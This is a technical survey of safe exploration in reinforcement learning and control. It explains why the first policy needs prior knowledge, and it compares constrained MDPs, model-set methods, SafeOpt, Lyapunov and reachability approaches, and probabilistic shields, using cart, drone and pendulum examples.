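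An asymptotically optimal program must try every plan infinitely often, including plans that might destroy it. Suppose it tries some plan only n times and then gives it up. Another possible environment has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The program's records are the same in both environments, so it gives up the plan in both and falls short of the optimum in the second. But if each attempt at a plan is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000.

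This theorem is about the long run and doesn't quantify the danger of π0. It also doesn't apply to a program that leaves some questions unresolved. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a program with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second action that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The program assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming, and it values each step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. After a failure at step 100, another trial is worth less than 0.46, so the program stops exploring. It may miss a large reward this way, but it also stops taking risks. The number of risks it takes before then depends on its prior belief.

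### Does zero violation require a known safe policy?

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and limits the expected total cost of an episode. With high probability, several algorithms keep to the limit in every episode if they start from a known policy whose expected cost is below it. The gap between that cost and the limit is the policy's slack.

The button argument proves that some prior knowledge is necessary when the limit on expected cost is tight. Suppose one of k policies always sends the cart over the ledge, at a cost of 1, and the others have a cost of 0. Choosing uniformly at random gives an expected cost of 1/k, whichever policy is the bad one. If the limit is below 1/k, every way of choosing the first policy exceeds it in at least one of these k cases.

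The best-known papers mostly assume this condition. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) run the known safe policy until their estimates are accurate enough to allow others. Without a known safe policy, they write only that "we may not be able to guarantee zero constraint violation". They instead keep the total excess cost bounded over any number of episodes, but cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones in that total. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) goes further and states that exploration without violations is impossible unless one makes further assumptions, because nobody can know that an action is unsafe before trying it. The paper makes this point in a remark with only a one-line reason, but the reason is sound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023)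 does not require a known safe action and aims for few violations instead of none.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call a known policy with slack necessary even in very simple problems. They cite a theorem from *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022), which states that an algorithm that respects the limit in every round will in general have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their slides, Bernasconi and colleagues place the impossibility in the case where the known policy lies exactly on the limit, with no slack. An algorithm could stay safe by repeating that policy forever, so the theorem shows only that slack is necessary for learning.

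Slack matters because it pays for experiments. At the start of each episode, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm chooses at random between the known policy and a new one. If the known policy costs β, the new one might cost as much as w, and the limit is α, the algorithm must pick the known policy with probability at least

(w − α)/(w − β).

Suppose a cart's fall has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. The known policy never falls, and an untested one might always fall. The formula gives 0.99, so the algorithm runs the untested policy in one episode out of a hundred, and the cart may well go over the ledge when it does. In the theory this is zero violation because the expected cost stays within the limit, but an engineer with only one cart would count the fall as a violation. If the limit were zero, the algorithm could never run the untested policy.

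Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out the price of starting with little slack. They too assume a known policy, with slack d, and write ρ for the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with slack of at least ρ/2, keeping to the limit throughout, and then uses this policy for the rest of the learning. Over T episodes its regret is of the order

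√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

and they prove that no algorithm that keeps to the limit in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

The second term comes from two worlds in which the costs of two tempting actions are swapped. A policy that is safe in both worlds can try these actions with a probability of only about d/ρ, and each trial provides about ρ² units of information, so telling the worlds apart takes around 1/(dρ) episodes. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 episodes for d = 0.01 and 10,000 for d = 0.001, ignoring constant factors. As the slack shrinks to zero, the number of episodes grows without limit, in line with Bernasconi and colleagues' theorem.

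### Knowledge that escapes the argument

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways to get a guarantee into those that rely on recoverable errors, prior knowledge or outside help. Different forms of prior knowledge support different first policies.

Bounds on the dynamics, such as a minimum strength for the cart's brakes, rule out some possible worlds, so π0 has to be safe only in those that remain. But a bound can be too loose to help, and an algorithm can prove that safe learning is impossible for some sets of possible models.

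*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that starts from a set of points known to be safe and explores outwards, visiting only places it can return from. The algorithm also needs an assumption that nearby places are alike. Without it, the program is safe within the starting set but learns nothing about what lies outside.

A trusted policy supplies a sequence of harmless actions, so π0 can be that policy. Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to have one because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Doing nothing is safe for a parked cart but not for a drone in mid-air. How much the program can learn from a trusted policy depends on what the policy does and how much slack it leaves in the constraints.

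A helper can point out the fatal button before anyone presses it, so the program gets the information without taking the risk.

If mistakes can be undone, the 1/k refers to something different. When a rope catches the cart at the edge, a wrong first action loses only one run, so π0 can be random, as it is in the simulated experiments with SPICE and VELM. Instead of knowing about the brakes, the engineers then need to know whether the rope will hold and whether the cart can hurt anyone before the rope goes taut.

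## How does a set of possible models make the first experiment safe?

When prior knowledge rules out enough possible worlds, some action may be harmless in all the rest, and the first policy can take it. This is the basic form of the first remedy that Anderson and colleagues suggested, a conservative initial model refined over time:

1. Write down the set of possible models, meaning every environment model that prior knowledge allows.
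2. Find an experiment that breaks no safety rule in any of them.
3. Run it and record the outcome.
4. Discard the models that could not have produced this outcome, and return to step 2.

If the real environment is in the set at the start, it stays there, because it produced every outcome. Each experiment is then safe in reality too. As the set shrinks, an experiment has to be safe in fewer models, so more experiments pass the test.

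### One unknown number

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which must stay between −1 and 1. At each step it changes to

x′ = a·x + w,

where a is an unknown constant and w is noise between −0.05 and 0.05. Engineers know only that a lies between 0 and 4. They choose a starting value, let the system run for one step and then put it back.

The worst case is a = 4 with the noise pushing outwards. A positive start is safe in every possible model if 4x + 0.05 ≤ 1, so x can be at most 0.2375. Suppose the engineers start there and observe a next state of 0.4. The noise contributed at most 0.05 in either direction, so a × 0.2375 lies between 0.35 and 0.45, and a lies between about 1.47 and 1.89. The next start must satisfy 1.89x + 0.05 ≤ 1, which allows values up to about 0.50, roughly double the earlier limit.

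Starting farther out also gives a more precise estimate of a. One measurement from a start at x confines a to an interval of width 0.1/x, which is 0.42 for the first start and 0.2 for a start at 0.5. If the second run ends at 0.85, a lies between 1.6 and 1.8 and the safe range grows to 0.53. If the true value of a is 1.7, knowing it exactly would extend the range only to 0.56, so the first experiment brought most of the gain.

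Without an upper bound on a, any start except x = 0 could lead outside the permitted range. From x = 0, the next state is only noise, whatever a is, so starting there is safe but gives no information about a, just like pressing "wait".

But the bound can be very loose. If the engineers know only that a is below 40, the first safe start is about 0.024. Suppose the real a is 1.7 and the noise happens to be close to zero. The next state is then about 0.04, from which they can conclude that a is at most 3.8. This single tiny experiment gives them a tighter bound than they had in the original example.

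All of this relies on resetting the system after each step. Without resets, a system that starts at 0.2375 with a = 1.7 and no noise would go to 0.40, then 0.69, then 1.17, breaking the rule on the third step.

### Checking infinitely many models at once

Real machines have several state variables and many unknown numbers. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) gave a general definition of the recipe and determined when a computer can carry it out.

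In this framework, an unknown function maps each state to the next one. The function may describe a machine already running a policy, in which case the engineers choose its starting state and leave the policy unchanged.

A start is T-step safe if the state stays in the permitted region for T steps under every model not yet discarded. Learning succeeds if every start is safe given the data available at the time, and if the remaining models eventually agree to within a chosen accuracy. The engineers supply the initial set of models.

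Suppose the dynamics are linear, so the next state is x′ = A·x, where x is a list of n numbers and A is an unknown n-by-n matrix. Prior knowledge is a set of linear inequalities on A, for example that each entry lies between −4 and 4. The permitted region has flat sides, each described by an inequality of the form h·x ≤ b. A start x is one-step safe if, for every side, the largest value of h·A·x over all matrices A that are still possible is at most b.

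There are infinitely many matrices, but for a fixed x, finding the worst one is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers solve quickly. The problem is harder because the computer also has to choose x. A classical result called duality helps because the maximum of a linear program equals the minimum of a partner program, and any solution of the partner gives an upper bound on the original's maximum.

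The one-number example shows how such a proof works. The engineers know that a ≤ 4 and −a ≤ 0. Choose two weights μ1 and μ2, neither of them negative, with μ1 − μ2 = x. Then

a·x = μ1·a + μ2·(−a) ≤ 4μ1.

The start x is therefore safe on the upper side if there are weights with 4μ1 + 0.05 ≤ 1. For x = 0.2375, the weights 0.2375 and 0 prove that it is safe. Since these conditions are linear in both x and the weights, a single linear program can find a safe start and the weights that prove it safe. The program accepts exactly the safe starts. Earlier measurements add constraints on A, and a bounded disturbance reduces the margin, as the 0.05 does here.

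### At most n runs, or a proof that none will do

Without noise, one run gives the exact value of A·x for the chosen start x. In the one-number example, the first safe start would be 0.25, and a next state of 0.4 would mean that a is 1.6. With n state variables, n starts determine A if none of them is a linear combination of the others.

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks the safe starting point with the lowest assigned cost. If that point is a combination of earlier ones, it would provide no new information, so the algorithm moves it slightly towards a safe one that isn't such a combination. The algorithm either recovers A after at most n runs or finds that every safe starting point is a combination of earlier ones, in which case it reports that safe learning is impossible.

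That verdict is a proof, because all the remaining models agree on the earlier starts and, being linear, on every combination of them. No safe experiment can now tell the models apart, so the algorithm can discard no more of them and the set of safe starts cannot grow. Ahmadi and colleagues show that no other sequence of safe experiments would have done better, and that if one-step safe learning is impossible, so is safe learning over any longer horizon. An engineer who gets this verdict knows, before anything has broken, that safe learning requires better prior knowledge of the machine.

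In one of their examples, two state variables must both stay between 1 and 3. The two diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the other two between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only start that is safe in every model, because raising either variable could push a variable above 3 at the next step. The real system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which determines the first row of A and leaves one unknown number in the second. More starts are now safe, including (2, 1), and a run from there reveals the last number. A safe schedule fixed in advance could only have repeated (1, 1), which would never reveal that number, so safe learning here requires using each result to choose the next experiment.

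They also tried the algorithm on 100 random systems with four state variables, each of which had to stay between −1 and 1. The entries of A could be anything from −4 to 4, so the absolute values of the four starting values could add up to at most 0.25 in the first run. The algorithm recovered all 100 systems in four runs. Using each result as soon as it came in also lowered the average total cost to −1.22, compared with −0.77 for a schedule fixed in advance. The simulated systems were exactly linear and free of noise. With noise, the linear program still finds exactly the safe starts, but n runs only narrow the set of possible models, as the one-number example showed.

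### Longer runs and nonlinear systems

Longer horizons matter because a moving robot can't be reset after every step. A two-step run shows what A does to two states, the starting state and the one that follows it. About n/2 runs are therefore enough to determine A for almost all systems, with a few exceptions such as a system that never moves. The safety check becomes a semidefinite program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but can still be solved efficiently. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact and efficient method for three or more steps.

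Deciding whether a run with no time limit will stay safe from a given starting point is NP-hard, even when A is known. The method therefore computes an inner approximation, a smaller set that contains only safe starting points but may omit some. A single run of n steps from a random point in this set is almost always enough to determine A.

In return, the engineers have to know more at the outset. Every model in the initial set must be stable, meaning that the state eventually decays to zero on its own. The one-number system, where a can be as large as 4, does not qualify. If the unknown function describes a robot with π0 already running, the engineers must know that π0 would steady the robot in every model they consider possible, which is a lot to know about a first policy.

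The stricter safety requirement does not necessarily raise the total cost of learning. On 100 random systems with two state variables, that cost averaged 3.53 for one-step safety, 1.95 for two-step safety and 2.02 for unlimited safety. One-step learning had the highest total because it needed two starts, while the longer runs needed only one.

For nonlinear systems, Ahmadi and colleagues add an unknown function g(x) to A·x and assume a limit on its size. In a simulated example with four variables and a limit of 0.1, 30 safe starts expanded the safe region to almost the size it would have had if A were known. They also fitted a model to the first eight observations. Requiring the fit to respect the prior limits that made the first runs safe reduced its typical error from 0.257 to 0.085.

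The size of the limit on g can matter a great deal. In an example with an unlimited horizon, the computer found a usable region of safe starts when g could be up to 2% or 4% of the size of the state. At 6%, the only safe start was zero. One of the possible linear parts shrinks the state by only 5% per step in its slowest direction, so a nonlinear part of 6% can make the state grow instead.

### A known safe setting and a smooth function

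Engineers often cannot write down equations with bounded coefficients, but they may know that similar settings give similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses this kind of knowledge. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each pattern gets a noisy score, and the algorithm has to find a good pattern without ever trying one that scores below a threshold h.

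SafeOpt relies on smoothness in two ways. With a Lipschitz constant L, moving a setting by a distance r changes the score by at most L × r. A Gaussian process supplies the error bars. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its kernel specifies how closely the scores of two settings are related, usually less closely the farther apart they are. Once there are some measurements, the process gives every setting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near measured settings and larger elsewhere. SafeOpt takes the interval

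μ ± √β × σ

and keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals, so that its bounds never loosen. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already known to be safe satisfies

(lower bound at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the cart always approaches the ledge at 2 m/s. The setting is the distance from the ledge at which it starts to brake, and the score is the length of track left when it stops, which must be at least 0.3 metres. The operator knows that braking at 8 metres is safe. The first run leaves 5.5 metres of track, or at least 5.3 after allowing for measurement error. If braking a metre later uses at most one more metre of track, L is 1 and every setting from 8 metres down to 3 is safe.

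If the floor might be more slippery near the ledge, the engineers may prefer L = 2. The first run then clears settings only down to 5.5 metres, and a second run at 5.5 metres clears them down to 4.25. Each further run halves the remaining distance to 3 metres. The larger L protects against a less regular floor but requires more runs.

SafeOpt considers safe settings that might be the best or whose measurement might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe and, after finitely many rounds, it finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach from its starting set. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt may never reach a better setting beyond an unsafe gap.

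Somebody has to supply the starting set. In the medical case, physicians would supply therapies they already know to be safe. The theorem also requires L, the kernel, a bound on the noise, and a bound B on the size and roughness of the function as the kernel measures them, and somebody has to supply these too. It assumes that one trial does not affect the next, so each run of the cart has to start afresh.

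The theorem's error bars are enormous. It sets

β = 2B + 300γ × log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the round and γ measures how much the data can reveal about the function. Even with B = γ = 1, the tenth round with δ = 0.05 requires an interval of about 211 standard deviations on either side. An interval that wide would rarely certify anything new, so engineers who want progress choose a smaller β and give up the proof.

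Later versions relaxed some of these requirements but kept the starting set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned the controllers of small four-rotor drones, starting from settings known to be safe. It did not use L and judged safety from the lower error bars alone. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also assumes that at least one input is known to be safe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) reduced the computation, but its first experiment still comes from an assumed "safe seed".

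### Extending the region where π0 works

SafeOpt evaluates a whole trial by its score. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies similar error bars to the dynamics to check every state a policy might pass through.

The safety check uses a Lyapunov function v, which gives each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the machine can never leave that set of states and must eventually approach the goal. Control engineers call this set a region of attraction.

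Because the dynamics are uncertain, the computer requires even the upper end of the error bar for the next v to lie below the present v. It can check only a grid of states, so it adds a margin for the states in between. If every state is within τ of a grid point, the margin is

(Lv × Lf × (Lπ + 1) + Lv) × τ,

where the three constants are Lipschitz constants for v, the dynamics and the policy. With all three equal to 1 and τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.03. At a grid state where v is 0.5, the upper bound on the next v must therefore be below 0.47.

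Learning starts with π0 and a small region of attraction. The algorithm considers only states and actions that keep the machine inside this region even in the worst case covered by the error bars, and picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It tries that action, refits the model, improves the policy and recomputes the region. If an update makes the region smaller, the machine can go back to the previous policy.

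Berkenkamp and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- The dynamics and the policies have known Lipschitz constants.
- The error bars, widened by a suitable factor, contain the real dynamics at all states and actions with high probability, even before the first measurement.
- Someone supplies a Lyapunov function. For a mechanical system, its energy is a natural candidate.
- π0 already steadies the machine within some small set of states.

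The last assumption is, in effect, that the first-policy problem is already solved. The paper suggests that an engineer design π0 from approximate equations, since most such models are accurate near the goal and get worse farther away. It states that π0 is not safe outside its small set. The algorithm can extend a safe region, but the engineer has to provide the first one.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The motor is too weak to save the pendulum once it leans beyond a certain angle. The engineers' equations understated the mass and left out friction. π0, the best policy for these equations, applied too little force and worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning.

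This shows that π0 can come from a wrong model if the error bars cover the model's error. But Berkenkamp and colleagues did not use the theorem's error bars in the test. They fixed the factor at 2 to learn faster, so the check holds with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states together. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases for a single check, and the chance of an error somewhere on a large grid can be much higher than 5%. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the grid grows very quickly as more are added.

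### A game against the worst disturbance

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let an untrained policy fly a real drone. They start from known equations, treat everything the equations leave out as a disturbance, and assume a bound on that disturbance at every state. The set of possible models then contains every disturbance within those bounds.

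A reachability analysis finds the safe states by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The controller acts to keep the machine safe, and the disturbance always takes the worst value its bound allows. The value V of a state is the smallest margin from danger that ever occurs if both sides play perfectly. If V is at least zero, some policy keeps the machine safe against every allowed disturbance.

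Suppose the cart's brakes nominally take 1 m/s off its speed every second, and a disturbance can cancel up to 0.2 of that. In the worst case the brakes achieve 0.8, so from distance d and speed v the cart stops with a margin of

V = d − v²/1.6.

At 3 metres and 2 m/s, V is 0.5 metres. The learning policy can take any action while V is positive, and full braking takes over when V reaches zero. In practice, the cart also needs a small allowance for its computer's delay of a tenth of a second. If the disturbance could cancel 0.5 m/s² of braking, V would be −1 metre in the same state, and the cart could not safely start there.

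With this rule, π0 can be any policy, even a random one, because the override keeps the cart safe. But the override needs the equations and the bound from the start. For most machines V has no simple formula, so a computer has to solve a differential equation on a grid of states, which again becomes impractical with many state variables.

The first bound has to be wide, so the safe region starts small. As the machine moves, a Gaussian process learns the disturbance from the differences between the measured accelerations and those the equations predict. The new bound at each state is an interval that contains the disturbance with a chosen probability. Recalculating V can take minutes, so in the meantime a faster check uses the latest measurements to estimate the probability that the bound still holds at the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes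 over even if V is positive.

Fisac and colleagues also prove that it is enough for the bound to hold at all the states that share one value of V, between the machine's present value and zero. For example, if the bound is correct wherever the cart's V equals 0.3, full braking at those states keeps V from falling below 0.3, and errors closer to the ledge do not matter. Checking this condition during a run takes a lot of computation, so for real-time use they offer the faster check at the present state, which gives only a local guarantee.

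The drone had to learn to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres, while an on-board controller kept it steady sideways. In one experiment, it started learning in mid-air with an untrained controller and found a suitable one without crashing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, notes that the safety analysis used only a simple point-mass model. In another experiment, the drone started with a conservative model and gradually expanded its safe region. The team then switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had never met. The drone retreated from the disturbed air when the fast check was running, but without the check it could hit the ground.

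These flights are stronger evidence than the simulated pendulum, although they too involved only two state variables, height and vertical speed. *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) objects that such an override separates safety from learning. The learning policy does not account for which states are unsafe, so it may keep steering towards them, and the sudden switches of control can have unexpected physical effects. This objection is more about how well the machine learns and how smoothly it moves than about whether the first flight is safe.

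The drone's first equations came from an experiment done before it flew. Fisac and colleagues put each drone on a scale, ran the motors at different power levels and measured how much lighter it became. This gave them the relation between motor power and lift.

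## Does a cautious starting model loosen enough to be useful?

A machine with a conservative starting model can stay safe by doing very little. The model is useful only if the first cautious experiments yield enough data to permit bolder ones, until the machine can do its job. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that this can work even for a machine that runs continuously without resets. Learners that choose their experiments less carefully have had more trouble, and in one test a cautious shield cut the reward by more than half.

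### Safe in every model, informative in at least one

Prajapat and colleagues' set of possible models contains every function that fits inside the error bars of a Gaussian process. A policy is pessimistically safe if, in every possible model, it keeps the machine within the safety rules and returns it to a safe starting set by the end of the horizon. It is optimistically safe if it does so with a small margin in at least one possible model. If the real dynamics are among the possible models, every pessimistically safe policy is safe in reality, and every policy that is safe in reality by that margin is optimistically safe.

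Suppose the cart approaches the ledge at 2 m/s, and engineers know only that its brakes slow it by between 0.25 and 1.5 m/s every second. A policy here is the distance from the ledge at which the cart starts braking. Braking at 8 metres or more is safe in every model, and braking at 1.33 metres or more is safe in at least one. If the real figure is 1 m/s, braking at 2 metres or more is safe. Exploration succeeds if it lowers the pessimistic limit from 8 metres to almost 2.

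The algorithm runs only pessimistically safe policies. Among these, it looks for one that, in at least one possible model, would pass through a state where the error bars are still wide. That model may be wrong, so the machine may never reach the state, but it learns something either way. If it gets close, it takes a measurement where one was needed. If it misses by a long way, the model was inaccurate somewhere along the route, where the machine has just taken measurements.

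Adding a noise term to the earlier bound on accumulated prediction errors makes this argument exact. If the model is accurate to within ε along the whole route and noise adds at most η per step, the real and predicted states differ after h steps by at most (ε + η) × (1 + L + … + L^(h−1)), where L is again the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch a gap in one step. If the difference is larger, the machine must have passed through at least one state where the model's error exceeded ε. Exploration ends when no pessimistically safe plan could reach a sufficiently uncertain state in any possible model.

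### How long the exploration can take

Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of runs, at most the largest n for which

n/(β × γ) ≤ C/ε².

Here β sets the width of the error bars, γ is the most information that n runs could provide, and C depends on the noise and the horizon. For the usual kernels, β × γ grows more slowly than n, so the inequality must eventually fail, which means exploration will end. With ten-step runs, a noise level of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, C/ε² is about 1,160. Even if β × γ were only 10, the bound would be about 11,600 runs, so it doesn't guarantee that exploration will end soon.

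Longer plans make the bound much worse. Because the machine may miss the states the planner aims for, the planner has to choose states whose uncertainty exceeds ε by some factor to be sure of an informative measurement. With L = 1.05, no noise, and error bars whose width can change by 0.05 per unit of distance, that factor is about 1.8 for ten-step plans and 59 for fifty-step plans. For the same final accuracy, the fifty-step planner needs an ε about 33 times smaller, which multiplies the bound on the number of runs by about 1,100, even before accounting for changes in C and the other terms. If L is below 1, plan length matters much less.

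Some of this sampling is unavoidable. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth dynamics, Prajapat and colleagues show that any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples times a power of log(1/ε). The bound for their own algorithm has the same form but a higher power of the logarithm. They describe the two bounds as close up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large for a machine with many state variables. With six state variables, the powers are 3 and 12, so at ε = 0.01 the logarithmic terms are about 100 and 90 million, ignoring constants.

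Their practical algorithm, SageDynX, therefore explores only where more knowledge could improve the reward. It stops exploring when the best reward under any possible model is close to the guaranteed minimum reward of the best pessimistically safe policy. It replans as soon as it has new measurements. It always keeps a safe way back to the starting set but does not have to go back each time.

In simulation, a drone had to trace a heart-shaped path and a car had to follow a race track. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX's accumulated deviation from the ideal path was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One never updated its initial model, and the other explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before attempting the task. At least on these two tasks, the cautious model loosened quickly enough to be useful.

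The first policy was safe because of conditions set outside the algorithm. The machine must start in a known safe set of states, with a policy that keeps it there in every possible model. In each model, it must also be able to move between any two states in the set within a fixed number of steps. SageDynX's reward guarantee also requires engineers to know the dynamics inside the set almost exactly. Prajapat and colleagues suggest finding such a set near a point where the machine is at rest by computing one Lyapunov function that works for a sample of the possible models.

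### Safe policies that no safe experiment leads to

Even unlimited exploration may leave good policies undiscovered. Suppose the cart runs on a circular track with a gap in it, and a policy sets the cart's approach speed. At 2 m/s or less, the cart can brake before the gap and reverse to the start. At 5 m/s or more, it clears the gap and continues around to the start. At any speed in between, it falls in.

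A cautious learner can gradually increase its speed to 2 m/s, but the next speeds it would try are fatal. It could go straight to 5 m/s only if every remaining model predicted that the cart would clear the gap at that speed. A Gaussian process trained on slow runs will not normally meet this condition, because its error bars widen with distance from the data.

Prajapat and colleagues therefore guarantee finding only connected policies. A policy is connected if one can gradually change it into a pessimistically safe policy without making it unsafe along the way. They state that a learner that runs only safe policies cannot reach safe policies that aren't connected. The best policy overall may be one of these, in which case "near-optimal" means close to the best connected policy.

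Whether a gap like this stops the learner depends on what the learner assumes. If the engineers know that the cart flies like any thrown object, they can calculate the jump from the cart's speed and the width of the gap, without trying the speeds in between. But a wrong equation would send the cart into the gap at high speed.

### Learning the odds one action at a time

With a Gaussian process, a measurement in one state also narrows the error bars for neighbouring states, so a learner can find out about a state before entering it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that can't do this. Their environments have between 202 and 2,000 separate states. Engineers know which states can follow from each state and action (the transition graph), but not the probabilities. The learner counts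 the outcomes of each action separately in each state, so an action that has worked well in one state is still untested in another.

An interval model gives every transition a lowest and a highest possible probability instead of a single estimate. A robust shield assumes the worst values in these intervals and an optimistic shield assumes the best. If an action has a 10% to 30% probability of leading to a violation and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

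How fast a robust shield loosens depends on how fast the intervals narrow. One way to calculate them uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After N trials, each interval extends from the observed frequency by

√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

in both directions, where δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. Suppose an action causes a crash 1% of the time, and the engineers divide a total error chance of 10% equally among 1,000 transitions. After 100 trials with one crash, the upper limit on the crash probability is still 23%. To bring it below 5%, the learner needs about 3,100 trials of this one action in this one state.

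Brorholt and colleagues' default method, called linearly updating intervals, gives up the statistical guarantee to learn faster. It treats the starting interval as evidence from a few imaginary trials, at most ten in their settings. With ten imaginary trials and a starting interval from almost 0 to 1, one crash in 100 real trials lowers the upper limit on the crash probability to (10 + 1)/(10 + 100), or 10%. At the same crash rate, the limit falls below 5% after about 240 trials.

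The shield allows an action if following it with the safest possible choices gives at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

### The first thousand episodes

Brorholt and colleagues compute a first shield before the learner has acted and update it every 1,000 episodes. Unlike SPICE and VELM, their method therefore has a shield from the first step, but this early shield is weak. With no data, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe under the robust reading, so the shield mostly uses its fallback.

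The fallback can be weaker than "least bad" suggests. If every action's worst-case chance of staying safe is close to zero, then all of them are within one percentage point of the best, and the shield allows them all. At this stage it can reliably block an action only where the graph shows that another is safer. This happens in the crossroads task, where the learner picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but has a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. A robust shield can favor the safe road before the first episode, because the graph shows, without any probabilities, that a violation is impossible there.

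The design also weakens the protection throughout training because, on 5% of steps, the learner picks at random from all the actions, including those the shield forbids. The chance that a 100-step episode contains no random step is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In crossroads, the learner chooses the road at random in about one episode in twenty.

As a result, the first policy has no guaranteed limit on risk. For the first 1,000 episodes, the shield has no data to support a 95% guarantee, and even a perfect shield would not apply to the random steps. An engineer could promise safety only in states where the graph rules out a violation whatever the machine does. Brorholt and colleagues aim only for few violations during training and accept that violations "may not be entirely avoidable".

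Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first learn an interval model from sampled transitions, then build the shield, and only then let the policy learn. The policy therefore has a shield based on data from its first learning step, but the shield does not cover the sampling, which must be made safe some other way. The method also works without a known graph if engineers supply a minimum probability for any transition that exists. For example, if every possible outcome occurs at least 5% of the time, the chance that a given one never appears in 100 trials is at most about 0.6%.

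### What caution cost

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. Learning without a shield was generally less safe, even though the learner received a penalty for every violation.

The price of caution was highest in the task called gravity, in which a vehicle collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and may get dragged in. The results for the final policies were:

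| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust, linearly updating intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Robust, Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

Without a shield, the vehicle collected the most reward but crashed almost every time. The default robust shield was about as safe as the shield with full knowledge but collected only 42% as much reward. With the Hoeffding intervals, the vehicle never crashed, but the small penalties for each step added up to more than the reward it collected. The intervals that carry a proper guarantee loosened too slowly to be useful in this task.

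Caution worked better in crossroads. Without a shield, the learner took the dangerous road, earned 9.57 and had a violation in 40.1% of episodes. With a robust shield, it took the safe road and earned 5.12 without any violations. But when the shield's horizon was 75 steps or fewer, the learner went back to the dangerous road and had violations in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield.

Even when all the probabilities are known, caution can rule out some safe policies. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. In their example, a machine ends up in one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. The limit on the risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states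 is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. A shield's decision depends only on the state the machine has reached, not on what the policy would have done in the other one. To be safe, it has to forbid the fatal action in at least one state, which blocks a policy that takes the fatal action only there and is therefore within the limit.

Brorholt and colleagues' shield avoids some of this interference because it checks each state without counting the risk already taken. Its 5% limit therefore does not cap the total risk over an episode.

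### When a robust shield makes the final policy less safe

In the aircraft task, a plane has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. One of the less cautious methods produced a safer final policy than the robust shields did. Its policy was unsafe in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for the robust shield with linearly updating intervals and 8.2% for the one with Hoeffding intervals.

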